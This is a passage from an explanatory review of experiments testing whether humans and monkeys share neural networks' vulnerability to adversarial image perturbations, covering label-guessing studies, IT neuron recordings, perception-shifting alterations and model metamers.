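People made few errors when naming a single altered picture, even at 16 steps, so the alterations had slightly biased a comparison without changing what people thought the picture showed. The bias still matters for the dispute about features, because people would have no reason to be swayed by alterations that exploited only quirks of particular networks. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the agreement between people and networks to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that affect both, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' account. People responded more to alterations from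 a transformer than to those from a convolutional network, perhaps because the transformer's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects.

### Guessing a machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled a network, including the patterns and static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. They asked participants to "think like a machine" and guess what the network had called each image. 98% of participants did better than chance when choosing between the network's label and a random one, and 88% did when choosing among 48 labels.

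These percentages count people who beat chance, however narrowly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that with 48 images and 48 labels, two matches were enough for someone to count as agreeing with the network. Blindfolded participants would have reached 45% on this measure. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people matched the network:

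| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, random wrong label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's second choice as the wrong label | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
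| Simulated 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to test how people were guessing. A network had classified one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. The researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options, which can also include an orange curve. Over ten patterns with similarly plausible options, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the wrong labels were random, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People had apparently been using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels, while the network gave its one answer a probability above 99%. With other patterns evolved for the same classes, agreement fell below chance.

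Most of these images show nothing recognisable, so they are weak evidence of whether people resist small perturbations. The 3D objects are the closest to the turtle, because Athalye and colleagues had altered them with the same method. People picked the network's label over a random one slightly more often than chance, but they were guessing what a machine had called the object, which doesn't show that they made the same mistake.

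### Neurons in monkeys

Researchers can get closer to a direct attack by recording from a monkey's brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. IT is the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects and corresponds roughly to the layer of a classifier just before the class scores. They fitted a network to the recorded responses, computed alterations that should change the response at each site, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and refitted the network to the results. The alterations became more effective over six days, and the effect of the faintest ones grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

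They measured the sensitivity of a site as

average over images of: (largest change in response within the budget) / (standard deviation of the response across unaltered images)

and measured single units in networks the same way. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet50. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two networks with adversarial training. The comparison also favours the monkey. For the networks, the researchers used exact gradients and took the best of 100 attacks, while for the monkey they had only an imperfect model, so the true sensitivity of its neurons could be higher but not lower.

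The neurons responded to changes with an L2 length of 1, which people could barely distinguish from no change (51% correct, where guessing gives 50%). At a length of about 4, on average, a picture from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as one from its most preferred. At 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the most preferred category.

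Monkeys and people seem to recognise objects reliably despite having neurons that are easy to disturb. Guo and colleagues suggested that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects the neurons' errors by combining signals from many of them or at a later stage of processing.

Later work makes correction more plausible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues altered pictures to push the responses of about ten IT sites in a chosen direction while disturbing them as little as possible in other ways. Across three monkeys, the typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 standard deviations, more than twice the unwanted change. The alterations were nearly invisible to the researchers, who suggested that many different states of IT may correspond to the same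 percept. They did not test whether the monkeys' perception changed.

Evidence from human brains is less direct. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) computed image alterations for models fitted to scans of human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, but noted that nobody knew how the brain itself would respond to them.

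The recordings weaken the claim that only artificial networks have sensitive units. They don't show that monkeys misclassify the pictures, because classification depends on many neurons together.

### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that an adversarially trained network's gradient is a much better substitute for a person's gradient than an ordinary network's is. They computed changes to pictures with a ResNet50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

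With alterations up to an L2 length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people named it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Alterations of the same length made using an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal. Showing the pictures for 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so extra time didn't protect people from these alterations the way it had in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment.

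The ordinary network's alterations failed, but that doesn't contradict Veerabadran and colleagues' finding. They measured a slight bias in people's choices between two nearly identical pictures, and such a bias would rarely show up when people have to name the animal in one picture.

It is harder to tell whether people were making errors. A length of 30 is about five times the usual limit for ImageNet, but well below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Guo and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues (2020), who showed that an attacker allowed an L2 length above about 20 can change people's answers by pasting in another object. If an alteration has drawn a recognisable bird over a dog, people who answer "bird" are describing the picture correctly. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid had changed in the same way. Elsayed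 and colleagues' alterations were even longer, at 48.7, but people with enough time usually still saw the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest alterations had a length of at most about 3.5, which is too short to paste anything in, and their effect was tiny.

The distinction between an error and a changed picture matters less for the geometric theorems that cover even perfect classifiers, because those theorems concern any change of answer. By that standard, people's answers can change after smaller alterations than most researchers had assumed. Alterations had to be about twice as strong to have the same effect on people as on a second robust network. But that network was probably an easier target, because it had the same design and training method as the one used to compute the alterations. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on how far people can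 be influenced.

### Images that only a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples change a network's response through differences that people ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the reverse, differences that people notice but that don't change a network's response. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a system, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make a metamer for a network, they started with random noise and adjusted it until one of the network's layers responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. All later layers then responded the same way, so the network gave both images the same class.

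People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise those made from early layers, but they did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers of standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. The same was true for networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random noise of the same strength did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so robust accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network is insensitive to the same image changes as people are.

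Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network learns to ignore some differences that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network. This is compatible with the training-demands view, because standard training never requires a network to distinguish a photograph of a dog from noise that produces the same internal response. But that view doesn't explain why the ignored differences vary.

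Nobody can make metamers for a person this way, because that would take a complete record of the brain's responses and a gradient. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's own judgements as feedback. This is closer to attacking human vision directly than showing people images made using a network.

### What remains of the argument

No experiment shows that people have no adversarial examples, and geometry gives some reason to think they do have them. Veerabadran and colleagues note that Ford and colleagues' argument about noise should apply to people as well, since people sometimes make mistakes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo estimated that random changes up to a length of 30 barely affect human recognition. In a 224-pixel image, noise of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.077. If a person misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, then by Ford and colleagues'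 formula at least half of the copies would be within 0.077 × 2.33, or about 0.18, of an image the person would misclassify. A change of that length is roughly an eighth of a brightness step per pixel value, which is too small for an ordinary screen to show.

The calculation assumes that the image alone determines the answer. But a person may answer differently on a second viewing, and some mistakes come from inattention rather than from anything in the picture. It is therefore unclear how far the formula applies to people, but it shows why failing to find examples is weak evidence that none exist.

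The evidence still supports a more modest version of the argument. Alterations within the usual size limits make ordinary networks wrong on nearly every image, but they shift people's choices by a few percentage points at most, and only in forced comparisons. A 52% preference between two copies of an omelette picture is a much weaker effect than classifying a turtle as a rifle in most photographs. No experiment described here made people confidently mistake one object for another when they had time to look and the picture still clearly showed the original.

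Human vision shows that a system can recognise objects accurately without making the errors that transfer between networks. This is good evidence that a system can recognise a turtle without being vulnerable to the turtle attack. But it doesn't show how well people would resist an attacker who could use the gradients of their visual system, so it can't settle whether a classifier can resist every small change.

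### What differs besides the wiring

If people really are more robust than classifiers, the reason may be what they learn from. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn in a moving, three-dimensional world that they also hear and touch, while classifiers learn from still pictures that photographers chose to take. Someone who walks around a turtle sees it from hundreds of angles and in changing light, and knows it is still the same turtle. This difference favours both the training-demands view and the view that robust networks exist but need more data than training usually provides. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which larger training sets made networks harder to attack. But training on a large and varied collection of photographs did not make CLIP generally harder to attack, so if experience explains human robustness, the cause may be movement and interaction rather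 than the number of pictures.

People also use vision for more than naming things, such as judging distances and picking up objects. A network that relied on a faint pattern to name a turtle could not use that pattern to grasp the turtle. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mao and colleagues in which networks trained on several tasks at once became harder to attack on each task. This also supports the training-demands view, because each added task is another demand in training.

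Other differences between brains and classifiers favour the network-property view. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, while most classifiers pass signals only forwards, and several studies found that adding such connections made networks more robust. Biological neurons also respond a little differently each time they receive the same input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar randomness makes both visual and auditory networks less vulnerable but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Both explanations remain uncertain, because longer viewing, which gives feedback more time to act, didn't help people in the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, and attackers have beaten several random defences for networks by averaging over the randomness.

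The eye may also make vision more robust. It sees sharply only in the central few degrees of the visual field, so some alterations that a network receives in full never reach the brain. If so, this favours the geometric view, because the brain would work with fewer effective dimensions than the picture has pixel values.

Adversarial training brings networks closer to people on several of these tests, but people don't learn to see by studying attacked images, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo don't claim that human robustness develops that way. Whatever robustness people have must develop in some other way, which suggests that training against the worst allowed change is not the only way to get it.
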